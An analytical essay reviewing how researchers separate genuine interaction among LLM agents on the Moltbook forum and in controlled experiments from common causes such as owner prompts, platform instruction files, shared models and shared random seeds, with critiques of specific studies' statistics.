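A new agent whose first post already fits its community may have imitated what it read there, or its owner may have told it to write that way. In the second case the resemblance has a common cause, and common causes can produce most of what looks like social life on a forum. Four accounts with one owner can comment on the same post within seconds of each other. An instruction file that suggests a topic can lead thousands of agents to write about it on the same day, and agents that run on the same model may share a favourite metaphor without having read each other's posts.

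Suppose an instruction file suggests writing about religion on half of all days. Two agents each do so with probability 0.6 on those days and 0.1 on the others, and neither ever reads the other. Each writes about religion on 35% of days, so if they were independent, both would do so on about 12% of days. In fact both do so on 18.5% of days (½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.1²), as if they were responding to each other. The excess disappears if one looks only at days with the suggestion, or only at days without it. For a common cause Z,

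P(Y₁, Y₂ | Z) = P(Y₁ | Z) × P(Y₂ | Z).

Researchers can hold a suspected cause fixed and check whether any agreement between agents remains. This is difficult on Moltbook because they can't see the owners' prompts and usually don't know which model an agent runs on.

### Human operators and the timing of posts

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li tries to detect human prompting from the times at which agents post. An agent that acts only on its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time. Li measures regularity with the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the gaps between an agent's posts:

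CoV = standard deviation of the gaps / mean gap.

Four gaps of 4 hours have a coefficient of variation (CoV) of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but a standard deviation of 5.2 hours, so their CoV is 1.3. Li classifies agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1.0 as human-influenced, and those in between as ambiguous.

The data run to 10 February 2026 and include 226,938 posts. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 authors had the five posts the method requires. Of these, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced.

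Both cut-offs are hard to defend. If an agent posts at each check-in with probability p, its CoV is about √(1 − p), so it has to post at more than three quarters of its check-ins to get below 0.5. Moltbook's instructions let agents decide whether to post, so many agents acting without human involvement would fall in the ambiguous range. An agent that posts at completely random times has a CoV of about 1, which is the upper cut-off.

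A strictly scheduled agent can also have a CoV above 1.0. If it posts every four hours for five days but loses 44 hours to an outage, its CoV is 1.3. If it posts every four hours for five days and then every half hour for five more because the heartbeat file has changed, its CoV is 1.2. The outage and the heartbeat change both happened during Li's study. Li removed gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the gap caused by the outage.

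The results also changed a good deal between versions of the paper. Li's first version covered ten days, required only three posts and included comment times. It classified 26.5% of agents as autonomous and 36.8% as human-influenced. In that version, two other signs of human involvement matched the timing. Irregular agents were more likely to belong to X accounts with no followers, and their posts contained more promotion and similar material. Neither association remained in the longer dataset. Li concludes that timing, content and ownership capture separate dimensions of human influence. A simpler interpretation is that two checks on the method failed, so its validity depends on a third.

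### The shutdown as a natural experiment

The third check uses a security breach that took Moltbook offline on 31 January. The site reset every agent's access token before coming back, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Li expected agents under close human control to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall.

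The second figure comes from the first version of the paper. In the later version, the overall share of irregular agents is 54.8%, so the difference is 33 percentage points, not 51. Part of the remaining difference may be circular, because an agent that posted before the outage and again soon after it has a gap of about two days in its record, which raises its CoV whoever controlled it. Calculating each agent's CoV only from posts before the outage would avoid this.

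Li's dates for the outage are also inconsistent. Li says it began at 17:35 on 31 January, lasted about 44 hours and ended at 13:25 on 3 February. But a 44-hour outage would have ended in the early afternoon of 2 February, and Li's data include comments from that day. Eziz's data, which come almost entirely from 2 to 4 February, do too. If the site was back on 2 February, Li's "first six hours" began a day late and missed the agents that returned first.

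Li's explanation of another result contradicts the argument about the first six hours. The share of active authors with regular timing rose from 9.2% between 30 January and 2 February to 47.9% between 3 and 6 February. Li attributes the rise to heartbeat-driven agents that resumed "before human operators re-engaged" because they needed no manual reconfiguration, but the earlier argument assumes they did. If an early return by either heartbeat-driven agents or human operators counts as confirmation, the shutdown can't test the method. The shutdown also fell within the first of these periods and may have caused the low figure of 9.2%.

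Even a clear result would show only that some owners paid closer attention than others. An owner who reconnects an agent within an hour may still place no limits on what it writes.

### Who started the viral episodes

Li searched for the earliest post or comment containing keywords for each of six themes that had attracted media attention. The table shows how regularly each item's author posted and how each theme's share of content changed after the restart.

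| Theme | Timing of first author | Share before and after | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine consciousness | Irregular | 10.2% → 4.0% | Human |
| Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans | Irregular | 0.51% → 0.18% | Human |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | Fell by a factor of 2.5 | Human |
| Hostility to humanity | Ambiguous (CoV 0.88) | 0.43% → 0.06% | Human |
| Talk of "my human" | Unknown | 17.2% → 4.4% | Platform's suggestion |
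| Secret languages | Unknown | 0.75% → 0.48% | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous agent, which Li presents as the main result. But only four of the first authors had enough posts to classify, and 15.3% of all classifiable agents counted as autonomous. If four classifiable agents were picked at random, none would be autonomous 51% of the time, and at least three would be irregular 39% of the time. The timing of the first authors' posts is therefore almost no evidence that humans started these episodes.

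The falling shares are not much better as evidence. Li takes a large fall as a sign that a theme depended on human effort. But talk of "my human" fell more than any theme except hostility to humanity. Li attributes that phrase to Moltbook's skill file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Promotional content also rose from 20% to 28% of posts, which lowered the share of everything else.

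Evidence that doesn't depend on timing still makes human involvement in the famous posts likely. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several viral screenshots were linked to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site. Journalists at 404 Media found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent. These findings show that humans could and did fake agent behaviour, but not how much of the site's content they wrote.

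The phrase "my human" is a good example of apparent culture. The agents that use it could all have taken it from the same file, but a reader who sees it in post after post might well conclude that they had developed their own idiom for talking about their owners.

### One operator with several accounts

Li's best evidence of a common operator concerns four accounts that together wrote 131,399 comments, 32% of all comments in the first ten days. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Almost all of this activity took place on 5 February. Someone who saw only the threads might have thought the agents were following each other around. Four unrelated scripts watching the same list of new posts could also comment close together, but they would be unlikely to start and stop on the same day.

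These comments were more varied than those of other accounts, with an average similarity within an account of 0.157, compared with 0.258 for the others. The variety is weak evidence of different owners, because one operator can easily give a model varied prompts.

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that Moltbook had no bot farms, because only eight of the 106,916 X accounts linked to agents controlled more than one agent. This count can't rule out one person running agents through many X accounts. The typical linked account had no followers, and 71% had neither a picture nor a description, as one would expect if many existed only to register agents. According to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*, the security firm Zenity Labs also suspected that automation and the use of multiple accounts made a fairly small network look larger.

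### The same statistic, read the other way

Zerhoudi and colleagues also calculated the CoV, combining posts and comments, for the 100 most active agents that were still active near the end of their data. They called an agent irregular if its CoV was 0.7 or above, and 99 of the 100 were. Li would take timing like this as a sign of human prompting, but Zerhoudi and colleagues take it as a sign of scripts that send messages in batches and then go idle.

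For these 100 accounts, the second interpretation is much more plausible. Their median gaps were under four minutes, and 26% of all gaps were under one second. One account performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is too fast for a person to have been prompting the agent.

But an agent on an ordinary heartbeat can produce the same kind of statistic. If it writes k messages in quick succession at each check-in, its CoV is about √(k − 1), which is 2 for five messages. Li excluded comments to reduce this problem. Li also discarded gaps of under a second as duplicate submissions, but Zerhoudi and colleagues regard such gaps as the mark of a script.

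Zerhoudi and colleagues add a formal test. If agents acted at random moments, the gaps between their actions would follow an exponential distribution, and the 545,833 gaps from the 100 agents clearly do not. But pooling fast and slow agents would produce a mismatch even if each agent acted at random, so the sub-second gaps are better evidence of batches.

High CoV is therefore compatible with a person, a script or a heartbeat. Low CoV is ambiguous too, since a person can schedule adverts to go out every hour. A test for a heartbeat should look for the clock itself. If T is the check-in interval and t₁ to tₙ are the times of an agent's posts, one can calculate

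R = (1/n) |Σ exp(2πi tₖ / T)|.

R is 1 if every post falls at the same point in the cycle and near 0 if the posts are spread evenly around it. Skipping a check-in raises the CoV but doesn't lower R. The clock may drift or restart after an outage, so the calculation should use short stretches of time.

Human control matters here mainly because one person, or many people reading the same news, can make several agents act alike. Knowing who prompted a post doesn't determine whether the agents interacted. An agent whose owner tells it to answer a certain post may write a reply that depends on every line of it, and an agent that nobody has touched for weeks may paste the same compliment everywhere.

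### Six changes to Moltbook's instructions

Researchers can observe the platform's instructions much more easily than the owners' prompts. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files from the Wayback Machine, dated 30 January to 5 March. They found six changes and compared activity in the seven days before each change with activity in the seven days after it, or four days after it for the last change.

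| Date | Change | Before → after | What overlaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Limit of 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect | The outage |
| 5 February | Check-in every 30 minutes, not every four hours | Posts with any comment: 90.1% → 32.0% | Caps of 8 February |
| 8 February | Caps on an agent's first 24 hours | Actions per new agent: 32.91 → 3.96 | New check-in interval |
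| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the "general" community | Such posts per day: 24,055 → 4,167 | Caps of 8 February |
| 25 February | Puzzle before a post becomes visible; looser advice on following | Posts per day: 12,176 → 31,629 | Redesign of about 1 March |
| About 1 March | New heartbeat checklist | Posts per day: 33,868 → 17,616 | Both changes of 25 February |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard constraints, unlike soft advice, work immediately. They see the clearest case in the 88% fall in new agents' first-day activity. From 8 February, the rules limited a new agent to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours.

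These caps probably don't explain most of the fall. The average number of first-day posts hardly changed, from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the supposed limit of three. Nearly the whole fall was in comments, which went from about 29 per new agent to about 0.4, far below the permitted 20. A cap of 20 could have caused that drop on its own only if about 2% of new agents had been writing nearly all the comments, at roughly 1,500 each on their first day.

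Commenting also collapsed across the site. It peaked at 2.2 million comments in one day between 4 and 6 February, and was below 10,000 a day by 11 and 12 February. New agents on their first day had written only about 700,000 comments in the whole week before the caps, so most of that collapse must have involved agents to which the caps didn't apply. Whatever stopped the older agents may have stopped the new ones. A better estimate would be

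effect of caps = change among new agents − change among older agents.

The rule against cryptocurrency promotion has a similar problem. Promotional posts in the general community fell by 83%, but their share of all posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. Other posts there must therefore have fallen by about 79%, so little of the drop was specific to cryptocurrency. The share had fallen to 15.1% by the week before 25 February, so the rule may have worked slowly.

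The effects of the last two changes can't be separated. Posting rose 160% after 25 February and fell 48% after the new checklist, which included an instruction not to post just because time had passed. Posting was still higher than before 25 February, so the fall could be the end of a temporary surge. The puzzle and the looser advice on following were introduced together, so researchers can't tell which of them, if either, caused the surge. The date of the redesign is also uncertain. Zerhoudi and colleagues place it around 1 March but divide the data at 5 March, the date of the archived copy, so their "before" period may include some days after the change.

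Advice had little visible effect. The files had long encouraged agents to upvote helpful posts and welcome newcomers, yet 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents ignore such advice until it becomes a step in the checklist, but their evidence that agents follow it after that is slight. After upvoting became a step, the share of comments with upvotes rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, while the share of posts with upvotes fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Making replies to one's own posts the first priority had no visible effect either. It may matter more whether the server enforces a rule or the agent merely reads it, but the archived files don't show which is the case.

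An example in a file can shape a population's behavior more than advice does. Every posting example in all 41 copies of the file used the general community, which ended up with 63.4% of all posts. Token minting inflated that figure, but agents that copied the example would have gathered there without noticing each other. Someone mapping the site might wrongly conclude that the agents were drawn there by other agents' posts.

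### How alike separate copies are

Even with different owners and no instruction file, agents would agree more than people do. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models and 301 people to name things such as a city, a colour or a flower. They put each of 12 questions to each model 50 times in separate sessions, so no copy knew what another had answered. Their measure is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match. If answer r occurs mᵣ times among N answers from one model,

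A = Σ (mᵣ / N) × (mᵣ − 1) / (N − 1).

If 30 of 50 copies of one model name blue and 20 name red, A is 0.51. For two different models, A is calculated by multiplying each answer's share in the first model by its share in the second and adding the products.

| Instruction | Copies of one model | Different models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name any valid answer | 58% | 36% | 14% |
| Match another player | 72% | 52% | 31% |
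| Differ from another player | 27% | 8% | 4% |

The first row is the best available baseline for agreement without contact or any reason to agree. Agreement ranges from 28% for the smallest DeepSeek model to 92% for Gemma 3, and it also depends on the prompt. When Ballestero and colleagues told the models to think thoroughly, agreement fell to 45% between copies and 26% between models. Giving the models personas based on the human participants moved them closer to people. Since many Moltbook agents have personality files, 58% is probably too high a baseline for them.

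The second row matters for experiments on conventions because agents that want to match can raise their agreement considerably without exchanging a message. The number 1 made up 5.8% of answers when models could name any number, but 78.8% when they had to match. A convention experiment therefore needs to compare connected agents with isolated agents that have the same goal, since isolated agents with no goal would make contact look more effective than it is.

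Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models had a less consistent advantage over people on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Models matched more often than people when just picking an answer, but when the aim was to match, people did clearly better on the Nottingham questions. Models from one family matched each other more often than models in a mixed group did. The baseline therefore has to come from the same kind of task as the claim.

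The mix of models can also change during a study. Suppose 20% of agents run on one model, the rest run on many others, and the figures in the first row apply. Two randomly chosen agents then agree 0.04 × 58% + 0.96 × 36% = 37% of the time. If owners switch models until 80% of agents run on the same one, agreement rises to 50%. The population would appear to converge even though no agent had read another's answer.

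### Similar texts and shared mistakes

Agents on a forum write sentences rather than single words, so researchers also compare embeddings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per model to each request. The average similarity between answers from the same model was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

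Answers to different requests have a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor comparison. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them were above 0.8. In one of the original tests, 61% of all same-request pairs were above 0.8, which is more than different ideas produced, but much of the similarity comes from answering the same question.

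Different models can still produce the same idea. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 answers included a river. People may well favour the river too, but how much is unknown because neither team has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Comments on the same post are in effect answers to the same request, so two comments can be very close in meaning although neither author saw the other's. Comparing them with random comments from across the site will make the similarity look like influence. A provocative opening post can likewise anger the first and the twentieth commenter separately. *MoltNet* reports that hostile early posts in a thread increase conflict in later replies and treats this as contagion, but the opening post may have caused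 both.

Shared mistakes might seem a better sign of a common source than shared good answers, since there are usually more ways to be wrong than right. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), models often choose the same wrong answer, especially if they have the same developer or architecture. More accurate models are more likely to agree when they are wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same answer 97% of the time when both were wrong.

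However, models' forecasting errors can be correlated even when their forecasts are unrelated, because each error is the forecast minus the same outcome. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions. If half the events happen and two models make unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.2, their errors still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) = 0.86. The reported correlations are therefore not evidence of shared reasoning until someone separately analyses the questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no.

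*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a better comparison for wrong answers to hard science questions. Models favour certain answer positions, so two of them can pick the same wrong option more often than they would if all wrong options were equally likely. The test shuffles each model's wrong answers among the questions, which preserves those preferences but removes any link to a particular question. In one comparison, with only 12 shared wrong answers, the excess over the shuffled data was not statistically significant.

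Small details of a study can also create a common cause. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that a model gets right or wrong together. Answers drawn independently from one model showed no such pattern. The pattern appeared when all the questions in one run shared a random seed (the number that starts a program's random choices) or the same worked examples in the prompt. Simulated agents that share a seed could likewise seem to act together.

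### What counts as convergence

A claim that contact made agents converge has to beat the agreement of the same agents without contact:

effect of contact = agreement among connected agents − agreement among isolated agents,

with the same models, instructions, memories and posts to respond to. The only difference should be whether agents see what the others write. *MoltNet's* finding that communities converge on their own templates has no such baseline. A simple one would give isolated copies each community's name and description and ask them to write posts for it.

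Comparisons over time also need to use a constant number of posts. Li and colleagues found that Moltbook's average content became stable within days, while individual posts remained varied. The similarity between daily averages approached 1, but between individual posts it was only 0.1 to 0.2. Li and colleagues call this a dynamic equilibrium, which is a safer description than convergence. But even the early stabilization may only reflect the site's growth, since averages over more posts are less noisy, as on Chirper.ai.

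### Controls for each cause

Before counting agents, researchers should group accounts that may share a human owner and treat each group as one source. Clues to shared ownership include names in a numbered series, registration within the same minute and repeated arrival within seconds of each other. Studies of timing should calculate regularity separately for each period between outages and schedule changes.

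Identifying the effects of platform instructions requires a dated copy of every instruction file and, ideally, a record of which version each agent fetched. Agents that check in every few hours will receive a change at different times. The file is the likely cause if each agent's behaviour shifts just after it fetches the new version, whereas contact is more likely if agents shift only after reading the output of others that have already changed.

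Of these common causes, the underlying model is the hardest for outsiders to identify. Only 1.5% of Moltbook profiles name a model, and 89% of those name Claude. A platform could record the model behind each request, at least where it runs the agents itself. Without that record, researchers can give the same posts to several likely models and report the range of baselines.

The remaining control is to shuffle partners, pairing each reply with a message it did not answer. As with word overlap and sentiment, the substitute message should come from the same community as the original, and ideally from the same hour and an author running on the same model under the same instructions. Suppose average similarity is 0.46 for real pairs, 0.12 for pairs shuffled across the site, and 0.41 for pairs shuffled within groups matched on all four factors. The excess similarity of real pairs is then 0.34 over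 the site-wide shuffle but only 0.05 over the matched one.

A strict shuffle can also hide real influence. If an idea spreads through a whole community within an hour, the substitute messages will contain it too, so the difference will be close to zero when influence is strongest.

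## Experiments that switch contact between agents off

Researchers who run the agents themselves can start the same population twice, with the same models, instructions and tasks, and let the agents read each other's messages in only one of the runs. Common causes then affect both runs equally, but chance can still produce a difference, so the comparison needs many runs of each kind. A public forum has only one history, so researchers shuffle partners instead.

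### What each arm isolates

Switching contact off removes the influence of other agents, but it also leaves each agent with less to read, and the agent often writes less. Separating these effects takes several versions of the experiment, called arms. Suppose agents A and B work on the same questions, and the outcome is the share of B's first answers that B later changes. The percentages below are invented.

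| Arm | What B reads besides the questions | Answers B changes |
|---|---|---|
| No contact | Nothing | 10% |
| Own text | Notes B wrote itself, as long as A's messages | 14% |
| Wrong partner | Messages an agent wrote about a different task | 16% |
| One-way contact | A's messages about this task, while A reads nothing from B | 24% |
| Replay | A's half of an earlier two-way conversation | 25% |
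| Two-way contact | A's messages, while A also reads B's | 30% |

Contact adds 20 percentage points. Of these, 4 come from having more text to read, 2 from the text being someone else's, and 8 from what A writes about the task. The other 6 appear only when A can respond to B. The replay arm provides another way to check those 6 points, because its recorded messages were originally real answers but don't respond to anything B writes now.

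*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, by Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), uses several of these arms. Two agents play a simple game for ten rounds, each choosing A or B, with or without exchanging a sentence beforehand. Across four small models, agents changed their choice between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% with them. Most of the difference comes from two models, Qwen and Granite, which switched more than 90% of the time without messages. Choosing at random would produce at most 50%, so these two were alternating between A and B in nearly every round.

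Any text might have broken that pattern, so Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different messages in the prompt and recalculated the choice probabilities. The messages included the partner's real message, the agent's own message under the partner's name, and unrelated filler with and without the partner's name. In Qwen, messages made individual choices more certain and the choice probabilities steadier from round to round. But a replay keeps the earlier moves fixed, so it can't show how the partner's reaction would have changed the rest of the game.

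Replays also need a baseline for how much outcomes vary by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) replays games of Werewolf, in which some players hide their role, after changing only the wording of what a player said. It compares these replays with resampled games, which provide that baseline. Neither politeness nor the range of a speaker's language changed how much the other agents trusted the speaker.

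### Counting runs, and checking for the effect of an agent's own text

Agents that talk to each other are not independent observations, so *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) treats each run of eight agents as one observation. The agents were copies of a Qwen model, each with a private brief about how to divide a public budget. In one arm they talked in pairs for 30 rounds, and in another they had the briefs but no conversations. All of them answered a ten-question personality test, unrelated to budgets, before and after the run.

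The outcome is drift, the sum of the absolute changes in five personality traits. Conversation raised average drift by 0.917 in one budget scenario and 0.912 in another, or about 0.18 points per trait. In the first scenario, each of the eight runs with conversation had more average drift than any of the five without it. If conversation made no difference, the probability of this result would be 1 in 1,287, or 0.0008, because there are 1,287 ways to divide 13 runs into groups of eight and five. Treating the 64 agents with conversation and the 40 without it as separate observations would have made the evidence look much stronger than it is.

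Another arm suggests that most of this drift did not require a partner. Its agents made as many model calls as those in the conversation arm but used them for private reflection. They drifted more than the agents with no conversation, by 0.688 and 0.713, or about three quarters of the full effect. The differences between conversation and reflection, 0.230 and 0.200, were not statistically significant. When Zheng and colleagues removed the randomness from the test answers, agents with no conversation showed exactly zero drift because they received the same prompt twice, so almost any added text could have produced some drift by comparison.

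This evidence doesn't fully support the title's claim about independence, because drift measures how far agents moved, not whether agents in the same run moved together. Treating a run as one observation is still the right precaution when its agents read each other's messages.

### A feed of other agents' posts

Usman and Williamson's preliminary tests exposed several failures of text measures. They fixed the protocol for their main experiment before looking at its results. The experiment has 448 trials, covering seven open-weight models, four topics, four random seeds and four arms. In each trial, 12 agents with different personas discuss a question such as whether platforms should label AI-generated content. Half start in favour and half against. In each of six rounds, every agent writes a short post, states its position and votes on other agents' posts.

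In the control arm, agents write their posts knowing only the topic and their persona. In the feed arm, they also see five posts from the previous round, ranked by the other agents' likes. The outcome is how similar the wording of the 12 final posts is, scored from 0 to 1 with rare words given more weight.

The feed raised similarity by 0.0082 in the four smaller models (95% confidence interval 0.0043 to 0.0121) and by 0.0109 in the three larger ones (0.0069 to 0.0151). The increase appeared for all four topics and in six of the seven models. The effect is small, about a hundredth of the scale, but it is good evidence that what agents read from others changed what they wrote.

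Unlike agents in the control, agents in the feed arm see other agents' posts, and likes determine which posts they see. An arm with five random posts would separate these two effects. Comparing it with the control would measure the effect of exposure, and comparing it with the feed arm would measure the effect of ranking. An arm with a feed from another trial on the same topic would also be useful. If likes put much the same five posts in front of all 12 agents, the feed is also a common cause of their wording, and posts from another trial might make that wording just as similar.

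More similar wording did not reliably mean more similar opinions. Usman and Williamson measured the share of agents starting on one side of the question that were still on that side at the end. The feed lowered this share by 3.9 percentage points in the smaller models and by 1.0 point in the larger ones, though the result for the larger models was inconclusive. About four fifths of the drop in the smaller models came from one model, Qwen 3.5 4B, where the share fell by 12.5 points.

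The other two arms test whether several hostile accounts persuade better than one. Campaigns with more accounts usually post more, so Usman and Williamson kept exposure equal. Each agent saw one hostile post in each of five rounds, for a total of 60 views per trial. The posts came from one account in one arm and from four in the other. On an opinion scale from −3 to 3, four accounts moved agents 0.057 further than one in the smaller models (−0.009 to 0.125) and 0.040 less far in the larger ones (−0.113 to 0.035). Neither difference is distinguishable from zero.

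This is evidence against a general advantage of spreading the same exposure over more accounts. But no agent saw two of the hostile accounts in the same feed, so the experiment didn't test what may be the main advantage of having several accounts, which is that a reader sees them agree.

### Two copies of GPT-2

*Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation* (Li, Huo and Johnson, 2026) compares how two identical copies of GPT-2, a model from 2019, behave with no contact, one-way contact in each direction, and two-way contact. Each run lasted 200 rounds, with ten random seeds per condition. A program labelled each output "failed", "D" or "other". D matters here because isolated copies rarely produce it.

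At the lowest randomness setting, an isolated copy produced D in about 4% of rounds. With one-way contact, the sender stayed at about 4%, but the receiver rose to about 25%. Reversing the direction of contact reversed which copy changed, and when contact ran both ways, both copies produced much more D. The receiver was not imitating the sender, because the sender hardly ever produced D.

Giving a copy more of its own earlier text produced a difference of only 0.029 between receiver and sender, compared with 0.207 for live messages and 0.221 for recorded messages from a third copy. The recording had to perform about as well as the live sender, because the live sender ignored all replies and so was no more responsive than a recording. Replaying one side of a two-way exchange would test whether responsiveness matters.

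The own-text result differs sharply from that of Zheng and colleagues, who found that writing alone produced most of the drift. The two results aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that researchers have to measure the effect of an agent's own text separately for each model and task.

GPT-2 is a poor guide to how current agents behave. It has 124 million parameters and no training in following instructions, and each message was at most 35 tokens long. At the lowest setting, a sender without input failed to produce a usable message in at least 60% of rounds, and the receiver's failure rate was 60 percentage points lower. Contact therefore mainly helped a stuck model produce usable messages again, although the difference in D remained after the researchers excluded failed rounds. The experiment still shows that contact can produce behaviour that tests of isolated copies miss,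 as it also did in the naming game. The rates, and probably the particular behaviour, are specific to GPT-2.

### When contact improves the result

Agents can influence each other without doing better. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Interaction Help?*, measure the benefit separately as

G = E[Q_I − Q_N],

where Q_I is the quality of the interacting system's result, Q_N is the quality for a declared system without interaction, and E is the average. G says nothing about how much influence there was. Agents that talk each other into right and wrong answers equally often have a gain of zero.

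The gain depends on the system chosen for comparison. Suppose five isolated agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote among them is right 84% of the time. If five agents that discuss the question are right 82% of the time, the gain is 12 percentage points over a single agent but −2 points over the vote. Researchers who report only the first figure would credit discussion with a benefit that comes from combining five answers.

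Wu and colleagues asked whether simple statistics could predict the gain without running both systems. One of their examples shows that, in general, such statistics can't. A receiver must answer a yes-or-no question and is right half the time on its own. A sender gives it a number, and the receiver uses only the sign. In one world, 80% of the numbers have size ¼ and point to the right answer, while 20% have size 1 and point to the wrong one. In the other, the small numbers point to the wrong answer and the large ones to the right one.

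Contact raises accuracy to 80% in the first world and lowers it to 20% in the second, so the gains are 0.3 and −0.3. But the small and large numbers cancel out on average (0.8 × ¼ = 0.2 × 1), and all the averages, variances and correlations are the same in both worlds. No one could tell from those statistics alone whether contact helped. The negative gain comes from the receiver using a useful message poorly, since a receiver that took account of the size of the number could be right every time in both worlds.

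A short formula closely predicted the gain in a narrow class of networks that track a moving signal, but not when its assumptions were relaxed. In grids of simple neural units, exchanging information with neighbours improved the result in all 20 conditions, by 0.10 to 0.38. Predicting that gain from averages and variances produced a 52% larger error than measuring it directly on the same 512 examples. None of these systems uses language models.

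*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same kind of comparison with 13 current language models. Five copies of a model had to predict eight hidden mathematical functions, and each copy could test eight points per function. In one arm, the instructions mentioned a shared message board but did not ask anyone to use it. Predictions were scored so that always predicting the average would earn 0.5 and perfect prediction would earn 1.

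The board raised the score of Google's Argon 4 by 0.314, from 0.629 to 0.943. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104, and the other models gained little or nothing. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 never posted, and its Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after finishing its work. When each agent had 16 or 32 tests per function and all functions were shared, no other agent read Fable's posts, so they were parallel output.

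Eichhorn and colleagues also varied whether the agents had the same functions, without telling the agents. With 16 tests per function, Sol's agents posted about equally often before they had read any messages (3.4 posts per run with no shared functions and 3.6 with all shared). After reading a message, they posted 7.7 times per run with no shared functions and 31.8 times with all shared. This is close to the counterfactual test, because the difference most plausibly comes from the content of the other agents' messages.

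Part of the gain may come from having more data, because five agents with eight tests each have 40 results per function between them. The experiment did not include an isolated agent with 40 tests, which would show how much coordination adds beyond the extra data. Sol and Astra's gains largely disappeared when each agent had 32 tests of its own.

Another arm replaced the board with a hidden shared folder containing one prewritten request for data, attributed to an invented agent. Sol and Astra wrote messages there in every run with four or eight tests per function. GPT-6 Luna's agents found the request in 149 of 150 cases but never wrote anything. When the folder was empty, no agent in any run tried to communicate, so the single request was enough to start an exchange for some models.

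### Beliefs on clustered and random networks

Conditions with contact can also differ in which agents are linked. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (Banerjee and Moghaddas, 2026) compares two networks of 30 agents, in which each agent has six links on average. In the clustered network, agents are linked to their nearest neighbours in a ring, so an agent's contacts tend to be linked to each other. In the other network, links are random. About 12% of the agents initially believe a forecast of 36°C in Boston for the next day, and the others can adopt this belief at each of 15 steps.

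| Model and claim | Final share of believers, clustered | Final share, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, temperature | 67% | 43% |
| Mistral-7B, temperature | 83% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, commuting time | 62% | 48% |

The beliefs spread further on the clustered network because agents usually needed several believing contacts before they adopted a claim. New believers in a cluster share contacts, so an undecided agent is more likely to have several believers around it than on a random network, where believers' contacts are scattered. The advantage isn't general, and the experiment used claims whose adoption was uncertain.

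No agent read anything another had written, so the agents exchanged much less than the word "contagion" suggests. Each received a line such as "4 of your 10 peers have already accepted this as true", calculated from the share of its neighbours that believed the claim. The researchers read the probability of adoption directly from the model, so the same count always gave the same probability. For a given claim and persona, an agent's probability of adoption therefore comes from a table of 11 values, one for each count from 0 to 10.

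The threshold also came largely from the instructions, which told agents to tend to accept a claim "if enough trusted peers accept" it, unless it was clearly false. Agents with a sceptical persona never adopted the claim, however many peers had. The experiment therefore shows how a network affects agents that are told to respond to the number of peers who accept a claim, but not that agents would respond this way without being told to. The agents still interact by the counterfactual test, because a neighbour's decision changes that number and so can change an agent's own decision.

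In another experiment, Banerjee and Moghaddas raised the share of permanent believers to as much as 40% and then lowered it to zero. Once everyone believed the claim, belief stayed at 100%. They conclude that a false consensus may be hard to correct. But nobody presented contrary evidence, and the remaining agents kept reading that their peers believed the claim. The experiment therefore shows that a consensus can persist without permanent believers, but not that it resists correction.

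### Simulations that give away their purpose

Larooij and Törnberg (2025) name a broader problem in the title of their review, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Agents in a simulation can really interact, and the result can still come from their instructions. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025, revised September 2026) examines this problem in 576 simulations from 350 papers. The name stands for six requirements. Agents should have varied profiles, interact and remember. Researchers should control the agents as little as possible, keep them unaware of the hypothesis and compare the results with real human behaviour.

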